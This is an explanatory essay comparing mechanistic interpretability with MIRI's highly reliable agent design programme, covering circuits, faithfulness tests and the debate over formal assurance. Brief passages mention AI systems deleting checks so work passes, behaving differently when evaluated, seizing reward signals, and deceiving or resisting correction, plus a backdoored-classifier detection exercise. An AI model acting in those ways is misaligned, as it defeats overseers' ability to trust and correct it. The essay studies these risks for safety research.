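# Mechanistic interpretability as a substitute for AI that is transparent by design

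## What does it mean to understand an AI system?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation goes on inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. It matters to AI safety because developers do not write the steps these programs follow. Some early safety researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to avoid this situation. In a programme called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), they looked for principles that would let people build a very capable AI and know why it was reliable. Developers instead went on to build AI by training it on data, and mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to recover afterwards the understanding that designers would have had from the start. Whether it can substitute for transparent design depends partly on what counts as understanding an AI system.

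### Units, weights and layers

An AI system includes more than its model, which is the part that is hard to understand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI model" for a program that turns inputs into outputs, often created automatically by learning from data, and "AI system" for one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface.

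Most current models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made up of many small units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into one output. The simplest unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters. They normally stay fixed while the network is in use, and together they determine what it does. The units' outputs for a particular input are the network's activations, which change with every new input.

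The lecture notes *Perceptrons* (Greenwald and Ewing, 2026) describe a unit that computes logical AND. It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. Two true inputs sum to 2, which exceeds the threshold, but a single true input gives only 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the same unit computes OR. The person who picked these numbers could have explained the unit completely before running it.

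Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No single threshold unit can compute it, whatever its weights and threshold, but a network with layers can. A layer is a group of units that take their inputs from the group before. Suppose one layer contains the OR unit and the AND unit, and both feed into an output unit with weight 1 on the OR unit, weight −1 on the AND unit and a threshold of 0.5. The output is 1 only when OR is true and AND is false, which is XOR. Language models use a far larger and more elaborate layout, the transformer, in which each layer adds its results to a shared running list of numbers, but they too have parameters, activations and layers.

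### How training sets the weights

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of threshold units could compute any logical function. Someone still had to design the weights by hand for each task, according to the course chapter *Rosenblatt's Perceptron*. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed a unit with adjustable weights and a rule for setting them from labelled examples.

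In the version that Greenwald and Ewing teach, inputs and answers are either +1 or −1, and the weights change only when the unit answers incorrectly. After a mistake, each weight changes by α(y − z)x, where x is the input that arrived through that weight, y is the right answer, z is the unit's answer, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the right answer was +1, the unit gave −1, and α is 0.1, then every weight whose input was +1 goes up by 0.2 and every weight whose input was −1 goes down by 0.2. Both changes push the sum towards the right answer. If any setting of the weights sorts all the examples correctly, the rule is certain to find such a setting. The rule contains nothing specific to AND or OR, so the same few lines of code find weights for either, depending on the examples.

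Networks with several layers need a more general method, gradient descent, which starts from a loss: a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of the desired ones. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write one out for a small network that has to squeeze its input into fewer numbers and then restore it:

L = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one number in the input, x′ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, and aᵢ sets how much that number matters. The loss adds up the errors over all the numbers and examples, and it is zero when the reconstruction is perfect. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. For each parameter, the training program works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss. It shifts each parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats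 with more examples.

### Weights that nobody chose

The developers of a large model choose the layout of the network, the data, the loss and the training procedure, but they do not choose the value of any particular weight or the method that the weights jointly carry out. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

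Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chose certain words over others. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Someone who inspects one can see all of the billions of numbers in its matrices, but almost none of them are meaningful individually.

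Size is only part of what makes networks hard to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that researchers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nobody specified a method for the network to use. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network learned a strategy that uses a Fourier transform, a technique for expressing quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

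The AND unit's weights followed from its explanation, whereas the modular addition network's weights came first and explaining them took separate research, even though people already understood the task. Sharkey and colleagues also point to networks that predict a protein's structure from its sequence. People cannot do this unaided, so there is no human method to compare with the network's.

### Three things one can know about a system

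Someone who relies on an AI system may know that it passed its tests, what it computes, or why it will keep working in untested conditions. These are easy to confuse because they coincide in very small systems. The AND unit has four possible inputs, so four tests cover every case. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, so any set of test images covers only a tiny fraction of them.

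A test result does not show which computation produced it. A unit that computes OR answers three of the four XOR questions correctly, and a tester who left out the case of two true inputs would not notice the error. The same problem arises in larger systems. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may work in radically different ways, one relying on robust properties of its input and the other on a brittle shortcut. They add that test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores, and that a model may learn to recognise when it is being evaluated and behave accordingly. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone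 do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

Knowing what a system computes can expose flaws that test scores do not. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A high score on fishing photographs would not have revealed this, and nobody who knew it would trust the model to identify a fish in open water. The example also illustrates distribution shift, which is any change between the inputs on which developers trained and tested a model and the inputs it receives in use. Here the shift is from fish in people's hands to fish in the sea.

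To know why a system will keep working, one needs to know both its mechanism and the conditions that mechanism depends on. If the AND unit receives the inputs 2 and 0, their sum of 2 exceeds its threshold of 1.5, so it outputs "true". This is wrong, since only one input is on. Anyone who knows why the unit works can predict this failure without running it, because the threshold works only if neither input can exceed 1. Engineers want this kind of knowledge about a machine before they use it somewhere new.

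Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. The first is much harder than the second. Researchers may know enough about a network to push its behaviour in some direction but still be unable to forecast what it will do next week, and on this definition they could fairly claim some understanding of it. Assurance that a network is safe requires something much closer to the ability to predict its behaviour.

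Safety researchers most want to predict whether an AI system is aligned. The *Singapore Consensus* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and observes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A coding assistant asked to make a program pass its checks is aligned in its behaviour if it repairs the program instead of quietly deleting the checks. Watching it repair a hundred programs is evidence about its behaviour on those hundred. Whether it has the intended goal, and would act on it when deleting the checks was easier and nobody was looking, is a question about why it behaves as it does.

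### Two routes to knowing why

One way to understand a system is to design it from principles. The designer states what the system should do, chooses parts whose workings are understood, and can explain why they expect it to work before running it. The AND unit is a small example, and HRAD aimed to do this for machines that reason and decide. Machine learning has a partial version in models whose form is easy to read, such as decision trees and concept bottleneck models. Developers choose the form of these models, but the parameters are still learned from data. Concept bottleneck models force the computation through a list of concepts chosen in advance. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy suffers when the list omits something relevant, and a fixed list is poorly suited to safety problems that nobody has foreseen.

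The other route is to train a network first and reverse-engineer it afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. If the hypotheses fail, researchers revise the division into parts or the account of what the parts do. Bereska and Gavves describe the full goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal notation for algorithms. The first step is difficult because individual neurons, which seem like the natural parts, may each respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers use tools called sparse autoencoders to try to separate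 these concepts.

### Features, circuits and the checking of explanations

Because neurons make poor units of analysis, researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents internally, usually as a pattern across many activations. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of their model Claude. When they amplified it, Amodei recounts, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This shows that the pattern influences what the model does as well as accompanying mentions of the bridge.

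A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In Amodei's example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin.

Researchers test such accounts chiefly by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network to see what changes. If they overwrite the output of the XOR network's AND unit with 0, the network still answers correctly when at most one input is true, but it now also answers "true" when both are, because the AND unit no longer blocks that case. In a large network, the choice of replacement value is less obvious. Researchers use zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on another input, and any of these may put the rest of the network in a state it would never ordinarily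 reach. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends the use of averages, arguing that an unfamiliar state should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. "The XOR network answers 'true' when at least one input is true" is plausible and correct in three cases out of four, but it is unfaithful. For large networks, researchers need a score. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes the probability that the model gives to a chosen output when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and divides it by the probability that the intact model gives that output. A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When only those 11 neurons were set to zero, the model kept 20 per cent of the original probability, so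 other parts of it could produce some of the behaviour without them. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer scored at least 0.95.

These are good figures, but they come from a model built as a testbed. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The faithfulness score can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found cases in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on fresh examples. The paper attributes this to the fact that researchers alter the network before scoring the circuit inside it, and two circuits may respond differently to the alteration.

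## What assurance was an AI transparent by design meant to give?

Researchers who measure a circuit's faithfulness start with a network that already works and then check an explanation of it. MIRI wanted developers to have the explanation first. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made the case for this and gave HRAD its name. The agenda came out that December under a different title, and MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, according to the institute's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. It appeared as a book chapter in 2017.

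Soares and Fallenstein wrote about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, and in particular about agents smarter than people. They asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. HRAD addresses only the first of these problems. Complete success at it would have assured developers that a machine would pursue the goal in its design, but not that the goal was a good one. A reliable agent with badly chosen goals would still be dangerous. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to cure cancer.

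### Why testing was not enough

The agenda's argument opens with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They looked for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls in a steady rhythm, using a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate designs, keeps those that score best and varies them to make the next round. One of the resulting circuits produced an oscillating signal by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, which picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. This circuit made no use of the board's capacitors, which are essential in oscillators designed by people (MIRI, 2015).

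The circuit had passed its test and would have kept passing in the same room, but it would have stopped working away from the computer. A simulation would not have revealed this either, because engineers would have modeled only the features they thought relevant, and the tracks' ability to carry radio signals would not have been among them.

Soares and Fallenstein expected much cleverer surprises from a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, because it might carry out plans that its programmers could not imagine. They expected these surprises to be harmful because more resources help with almost any goal, so by default such a machine would have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change it. They concluded that extensive testing and "a gut-level intuition" that the system will keep working elsewhere were not enough,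 and that developers also needed a formal understanding of precisely why they should expect it to behave well. MIRI still called testing essential.

The oscillator is good evidence that a search process can pass a test for a reason nobody expected, but weaker evidence that theory has to come before practice. The surprise did Bird and Layzell no harm, and they could have moved the board, watched it fail and run the search again, as engineers often do. The case for HRAD also depends on the premise that people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure of a very capable machine. Someone who expects early failures to be small and informative has much less reason to insist on theory first.

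### What chess programmers knew in advance

The other illustration is about what theory can do for people who build practical systems. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay, correctly, that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax. One of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He observed that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board.

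In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. It would build a tree of every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play had ended, then work backwards from the ends. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Applying this rule back to the current position shows which moves are best.

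No computer can build the whole tree, because there are far too many lines of play. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion 46 years after Shannon's paper, relied on approximations and heuristics, which are shortcuts such as judging a position by the pieces that remain. Programmers still know from Shannon's procedure that a shortcut estimates the answer the full search would give, so they can ask how good the estimate is and in what kinds of position it goes wrong. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be quite difficult to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without the ideas of trees and backtracking. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

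Their definition of formal understanding requires developers to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why they can expect this practical system to solve it. Shannon's paper did the first for chess. To do the second, someone would have to explain why Deep Blue's particular shortcuts came close enough to the full search.

Soares and Fallenstein write that understanding why a practical system works "must wait for the development of practical smarter-than-human systems". Until then, researchers could only work on defining the problem. Even a finished HRAD programme would therefore have left developers with much to work out about the machine they eventually built. MIRI made a similar point in 2015 when it wrote that people develop a formal understanding of a problem to find the concepts that practical designs need, not to run the resulting algorithm.

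Chess is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Researchers disagree about whether good reasoning in general can be described as cleanly. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, report that the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah doubted it. Christiano expected the details of reasoning well to be "messy", and Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build further layers of theory or engineering on them.

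### Four gaps in the theory

Soares and Fallenstein chose four subjects in which they thought basic theory was missing.

Realistic world-models concern how a machine represents the world and its own place in it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate, discards those that conflict with its observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Marcus Hutter later extended this to an ideal agent, AIXI, which also acts to collect rewards. Both stand outside their environment and exchange signals with it, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. An agent like AIXI would also probably seize control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. MIRI's example of a better goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The machine would have to identify carbon atoms in its model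 of the world, and still identify them after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. A solution would let developers know what the machine's goal refers to, and that this would not change as the machine learned more physics.

Decision theory studies what makes a decision good. A common answer is to work out what would happen after each available action and take the one with the best outcome. But a computer program will take only one of those actions, and it is unclear how to define what would have happened if it had taken another. The difficulty shows up when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defecting, even though the copy is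 certain to make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein feared that such reasoning could be good enough to support a very capable machine and still lead it to act badly in systematic ways. A sound theory would give developers a standard for the choices a machine makes unsupervised.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees all these consequences at once. A real reasoner might have the complete plans of a complicated device and still be unable to say which of two chutes a ball will roll out of, because tracing the path takes too long. Machines would face this uncertainty whenever they considered a complicated plan or the effects of running some software. To trust a machine's guesses, developers would need to know what makes such guesses reasonable.

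Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. A machine that improves itself, or builds a better machine, cannot check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to rely on general arguments, but it cannot use the obvious one, that its own reasoning is sound and its successor thinks in the same way, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too. Results in logic that go back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system that reasons like this becomes inconsistent. MIRI hoped to find a way around this problem, so that confidence in a first machine could extend to the machines that came after it.

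### Five requirements

These arguments imply five requirements for what developers should know. Soares and Fallenstein do not list them in this form, and their text supports some more firmly than others. The oscillator gives a simple example of each.

| Requirement | What developers should know | Example: the oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Precisely what problem the system is meant to solve | The circuit should oscillate on any board, with or without a computer nearby |
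| Justification | Why this particular system solves that problem | The rhythm comes from the circuit's own components |
| Coverage | That the system will behave as intended in situations nobody foresaw | The explanation holds near equipment that the engineers never considered |
| Timing | All of this before the system can do serious harm | The engineers find out before they put the circuit in a pacemaker |
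| Persistence | That it stays true as the system learns, changes itself or builds successors | The explanation also holds for the next version that the genetic algorithm produces |

Specification and justification are explicit because they are the two parts of the definition of formal understanding. Coverage is explicit too, because Soares and Fallenstein say that HRAD requires knowing how to design agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Tests alone cannot establish this, because a tester has to think of a situation before testing it.

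The timing of this assurance is partly an inference. Soares and Fallenstein say that when lives are at risk, certain theoretical insights must come before the application. They do not require the whole explanation before anyone builds anything, and could not do so consistently, since they expect the justification to wait for a practical system. MIRI went further in 2015. It wanted an unusually high level of confidence in a superintelligent agent before online testing began, and tools for inspecting such systems before deployment. Together with the warnings about catastrophe, this amounts to requiring that developers understand the system before it can do serious harm. They can do that only if the system exists for some time before it can do such harm.

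The claim that the assurance was meant to last also has to be pieced together. Vingean reflection explicitly covers self-modification and successors. The extension to ordinary learning comes from the diamond problem, in which a goal has to keep its meaning while the machine's picture of the world changes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) supports this reading by equating HRAD with the question of how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. But Soares and Fallenstein also wanted programmers to be able to correct a flawed agent, so the developers' knowledge of what the machine will do has to last even if its goals change.

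### Why HRAD was not a promise of proof

Before it published the agenda, MIRI rejected the common view that it was promising a mathematical proof that an AI was safe. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) compares such a proof with those in cryptography, where "provably secure" systems have failed in several ways. The proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved. They may also leave out something an attacker can do, such as measuring the power a computer uses while it decrypts a message. Some proofs are also wrong. In 2009 researchers broke a digital signature scheme whose published four-page security proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

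With AI too, nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of safe behaviour captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no mistake. MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid phrases such as "provably Friendly" ("Friendly" was the institute's word at the time for AI that benefits people). But the misunderstanding had a basis, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, had written in 2008 of "provably correct Friendly AI". MIRI added this example to its article after a reader pointed it out.

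Yudkowsky explained in 2005 that he valued proof because, in a consistent formal system, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If each step of an ordinary argument has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a ten-step argument is sound about 99 per cent of the time, but a ten-thousand-step argument is sound only about once in 22,000 tries. A machine that rewrote itself many times would need something like the reliability of proof to keep small risks from accumulating.

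MIRI therefore saw proof as necessary for some part of the machine, though never sufficient. In its 2013 article, it wrote, "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." It added that developers would probably not need to verify an entire system and might verify only its top layer of control. MIRI was still hopeful in 2016, when it wrote in *New paper* that a basic formal theory of reliable reasoning could make possible "very strong guarantees" about the behaviour of advanced AI.

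HRAD's supporters gave different accounts of what it would achieve, and Rice and Manheim distinguish four. The most modest is that HRAD would produce some useful knowledge. Another, "deconfusion", which MIRI's staff favoured, is that researchers who clearly understand ideas such as agency are more likely to notice and fix problems in any AI they build. A more ambitious account is that HRAD would yield a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, and that the agent's operators would have a good idea of how it reasons. The most ambitious is that the theory would let people roughly predict what any agent would do, including one that developers had trained without understanding it.

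Rice and Manheim distinguish the last two accounts using P(x), which means that people can understand and predict the advanced AI system x in a satisfying way. Building from the ground up needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x, whereas general prediction needs P(x) to be true for every x. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for general prediction. Transparency by design corresponds to P(x) being true for at least one x, and deconfusion could succeed without achieving this.

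### Dewey's assessment and MIRI's replies

Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made a grant to MIRI. In 2017 he published an assessment of HRAD, warning that some of the assessment was very likely mistaken. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying as accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about advanced AI unless they had a description of what it was doing that justified confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would supply such a description.

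Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible, if HRAD matured while little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research, and considered the lower figure the one that mattered for decisions.

Dewey's main technical reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory were close to the kind of result that HRAD sought, but people had not been able to use them this way. A neural network that predicts its next input might in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but Dewey thought the two might differ so much that the description would not help anyone understand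 how the network worked or failed. He also thought it plausible that any practical system would have to depart so far from the ideal that it lost most of the ideal's attractive properties.

Dewey also gave weight to other researchers' views. The Open Philanthropy Project had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own technical advisers, to review five HRAD papers. Some reviewers found the work novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that HRAD had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work. Dewey acknowledged that such judgments can be misleading. He considered MIRI's decision theory a very significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

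The fall from 20 to 10 per cent came from an alternative he found more promising, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Drawing on Christiano's work, he argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of human judgement, because even a vague one would rule out killing the user. He also expected that if poor theoretical understanding left many unknown problems, some would show up as failures in earlier systems, where researchers could learn from them. He granted that some failures would not show up early, such as when a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

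Soares replied in a published comment. He compared the mistakes that worried him to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Such a choice looks small at the time and is very hard to undo. He did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" before it was worth running, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system did not work. On the lack of precedents, he argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which practitioners do use, were better comparisons. He also said that MIRI did not expect each research topic to prevent one particular kind of failure. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying that the problems should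 help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds.

Dewey's doubts about applicability have held up well, since the most capable systems are still trained neural networks and nobody designs them from HRAD's theories. That does not answer Soares's claim, which was about what people would need in order to trust an advanced AI, whatever they built. The two disagree largely about whether trouble in weaker systems will reveal the problems that matter in stronger ones. Dewey still favoured funding some HRAD work, partly because hardly anyone else would do it and partly because he took seriously the chance that MIRI was right. He was ambivalent about funding more than MIRI was already doing.

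### What MIRI did with the programme

MIRI had begun to divide its effort before Dewey wrote. In 2016 it announced its second agenda, on advanced systems developed from the machine learning of the time, and planned to spend about half its research time on it. Work on the original topics continued, but they were regrouped. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) groups logical uncertainty with several problems about modelling the world, under the heading "embedded world-models".

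A larger change came in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Soares, writing for the institute, described work on the HRAD problems as deconfusion, not as a source of blueprints. His example of progress was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. A few years earlier, nobody had been able to write down a theory of how to do this, even in principle. He accepted that machine learning researchers had no practical use for the result.

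The update also announced a more literal attempt at transparency by design. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for whatever scores best, as an alternative to gradient descent, and wanted them to be "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Soares said that they would not compete with machine learning on speed or efficiency and would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. He thought that making today's kind of system more robust would still leave it too opaque to align once it became very capable.

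MIRI decided at the same time to keep most of its new results private by default. Soares gave several reasons, including that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider publication. He acknowledged that MIRI would lose some useful criticism from outside and that donors would find its work harder to judge. The policy also made it hard for outsiders to tell how close MIRI came to an alternative to gradient descent.

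By 2024 MIRI had largely given up on this route. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) cites the institute's explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about such work producing significant results in the time available. According to a footnote in *miri 2024 mission and strategy update*, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would prefer that people first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem to their smarter successors.

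## What would interpretability have to show to give the same assurance?

MIRI has largely ended its search for a transparent design, so developers who want the assurance that HRAD aimed for would have to get it from the networks they already train. They would need an explanation of a network that they could rely on as an engineer relies on a design. Researchers have proposed several standards for such an explanation, which differ on how closely it must match the network and who must be able to follow it.

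### How complete is a full explanation?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reported that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI, believed very strong interpretability was possible. Olah commented that the report was fairly accurate. He pictured something like a compiler run backwards. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions for a machine, and interpretability researchers would turn a trained network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah thought researchers could do this if they were willing to put in the work, even if that meant inspecting every neuron.

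The programmer Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant identical for every input or only right about the important things. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team but did not claim to speak for him, answered that exact identity is nearly impossible because computers round numbers off. His working standard was an interpretable network that could replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. This standard let researchers round the weights and remove any that did not affect accuracy, but a readable approximation of the network would not meet it.

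Anyone can check Goh's standard by measuring accuracy, but the result depends on which examples the testers chose. Olah's team practised on a game in which one researcher secretly alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and another has to find the change by studying the network's internals. If no test picture contains both animals, someone could remove the weights behind the secret rule without changing the measured accuracy. The readable replacement would then meet Goh's standard but lack the behaviour that the researchers most needed to find.

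Daniel Filan's *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) proposes a stricter standard. Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted tools that turn a network into pseudocode that its developers could read without running it. The pseudocode could use steps such as "sort" or "detect cats" if each step broke down into further pseudocode, ideally ending in pieces so small that a person could work out what each one does with pen and paper within an hour. The reassembled pieces should give the original network, or one so close that the differences are irrelevant. Filan added that developers should presumably deploy the rebuilt network, since that is the one they have explained. This would deal with the rifle rule, because a rule missing from the explanation would also be missing from the deployed network.

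Filan asked only that a system be clear to its developers, and he did not expect any one of them to understand all of it. In a later discussion he compared this to laptops. Nobody can follow everything that happens in one, down to the individual gates, but the companies that make them understand the main parts and how they combine. Dai doubted that a trained network would break down so neatly. He had once been unable to find a bug in a data compression program, even though people had written it, so he rewrote it from scratch.

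Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, accepts in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. He proposes two kinds of test to measure progress, one of which is for features. Researchers describe when a feature becomes active, then use only the description to predict its activation on various inputs. They replace the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and see whether it performs as well. If a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge but its description is "bridges", the predictions will be too high whenever a text mentions another bridge, and the network's answers may get worse.

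Gao's other test is whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. The 11-neuron circuit in *Sparse Transformer* was nearly sufficient but not strictly necessary, since the model could partly do without it. Gao favours causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. In the XOR network, the AND unit is supposed to detect only whether both inputs are true. If that is right, researchers can take its output from a case with one true input, use it in a case with none, and get the same answer. If the answer changes, the explanation contains a mistake.

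According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. One commenter on his post asked what he meant by full understanding. If it means that a person can correctly answer any question about the system, then even with plenty of time for a single question, that person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter thought this unattainable, which other researchers dispute. But it is a fair description of what assurance requires, because a developer who wants to know that a network will not do something needs to know about all of its parts.

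### Right answers by the wrong steps

Goh's standard and Gao's tests measure how well a network performs when researchers use the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the steps match too. To check this, researchers compare the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer with the network's own.

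The XOR network shows why the steps matter. Someone might explain its OR and AND units as one unit that detects "first input but not second" and another that detects "second input but not first". This explanation gives the right output in all four cases, but it is wrong about the units. When both inputs are true, it predicts that both units output 0, but they both output 1. The mistake makes no difference to the final output until the network gets an unusual input. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the OR and AND units both reach their thresholds and cancel out, so the network outputs "false". A network that worked as the explanation describes would output "true".

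Faithfulness cannot be the only requirement, because a complete copy of the weights would match every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation compresses, meaning that it is a shorter description from which one could reproduce or predict what the network does. Surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations, also weighs their length against what they leave unexplained. People must also be able to use the explanation, and compression doesn't guarantee that, since a zip archive is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

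Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and could be shown to be false. This excludes a plausible story about a network's behaviour that no experiment could contradict. They also say that the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training examples. If the conjecture is false, even a perfectly faithful account of a network might be of no use to its developers.

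### What HRAD's requirements ask of interpretability

Even an explanation that met all these standards would only partly satisfy HRAD's five requirements, because some of what developers need to know cannot be learned by studying the network.

| Requirement | What interpretability would have to supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An account of the task or goal that the network's computation serves | A statement of the task or goal it should serve |
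| Justification | A tested, step-by-step account of how this network produces its behaviour | A specification to compare that account with |
| Coverage | The conditions that each mechanism depends on, and reasons to think no other part of the network will interfere | Some idea of how conditions in the world might change |
| Timing | A finished analysis before the network can do serious harm | A decision about when that point comes, and the willingness to stop there |
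| Persistence | A new analysis after each change, or a reason to expect the mechanism to survive | Control over who changes the network and when |

Interpretability comes closest to HRAD on justification, and in one respect it could do better. Soares and Fallenstein had to postpone justification until someone built a practical system, but interpretability researchers can study the weights a company is about to release. Dewey's worry about the distance between HRAD's ideal and any practical system does not apply to their explanations, because those start from the practical system.

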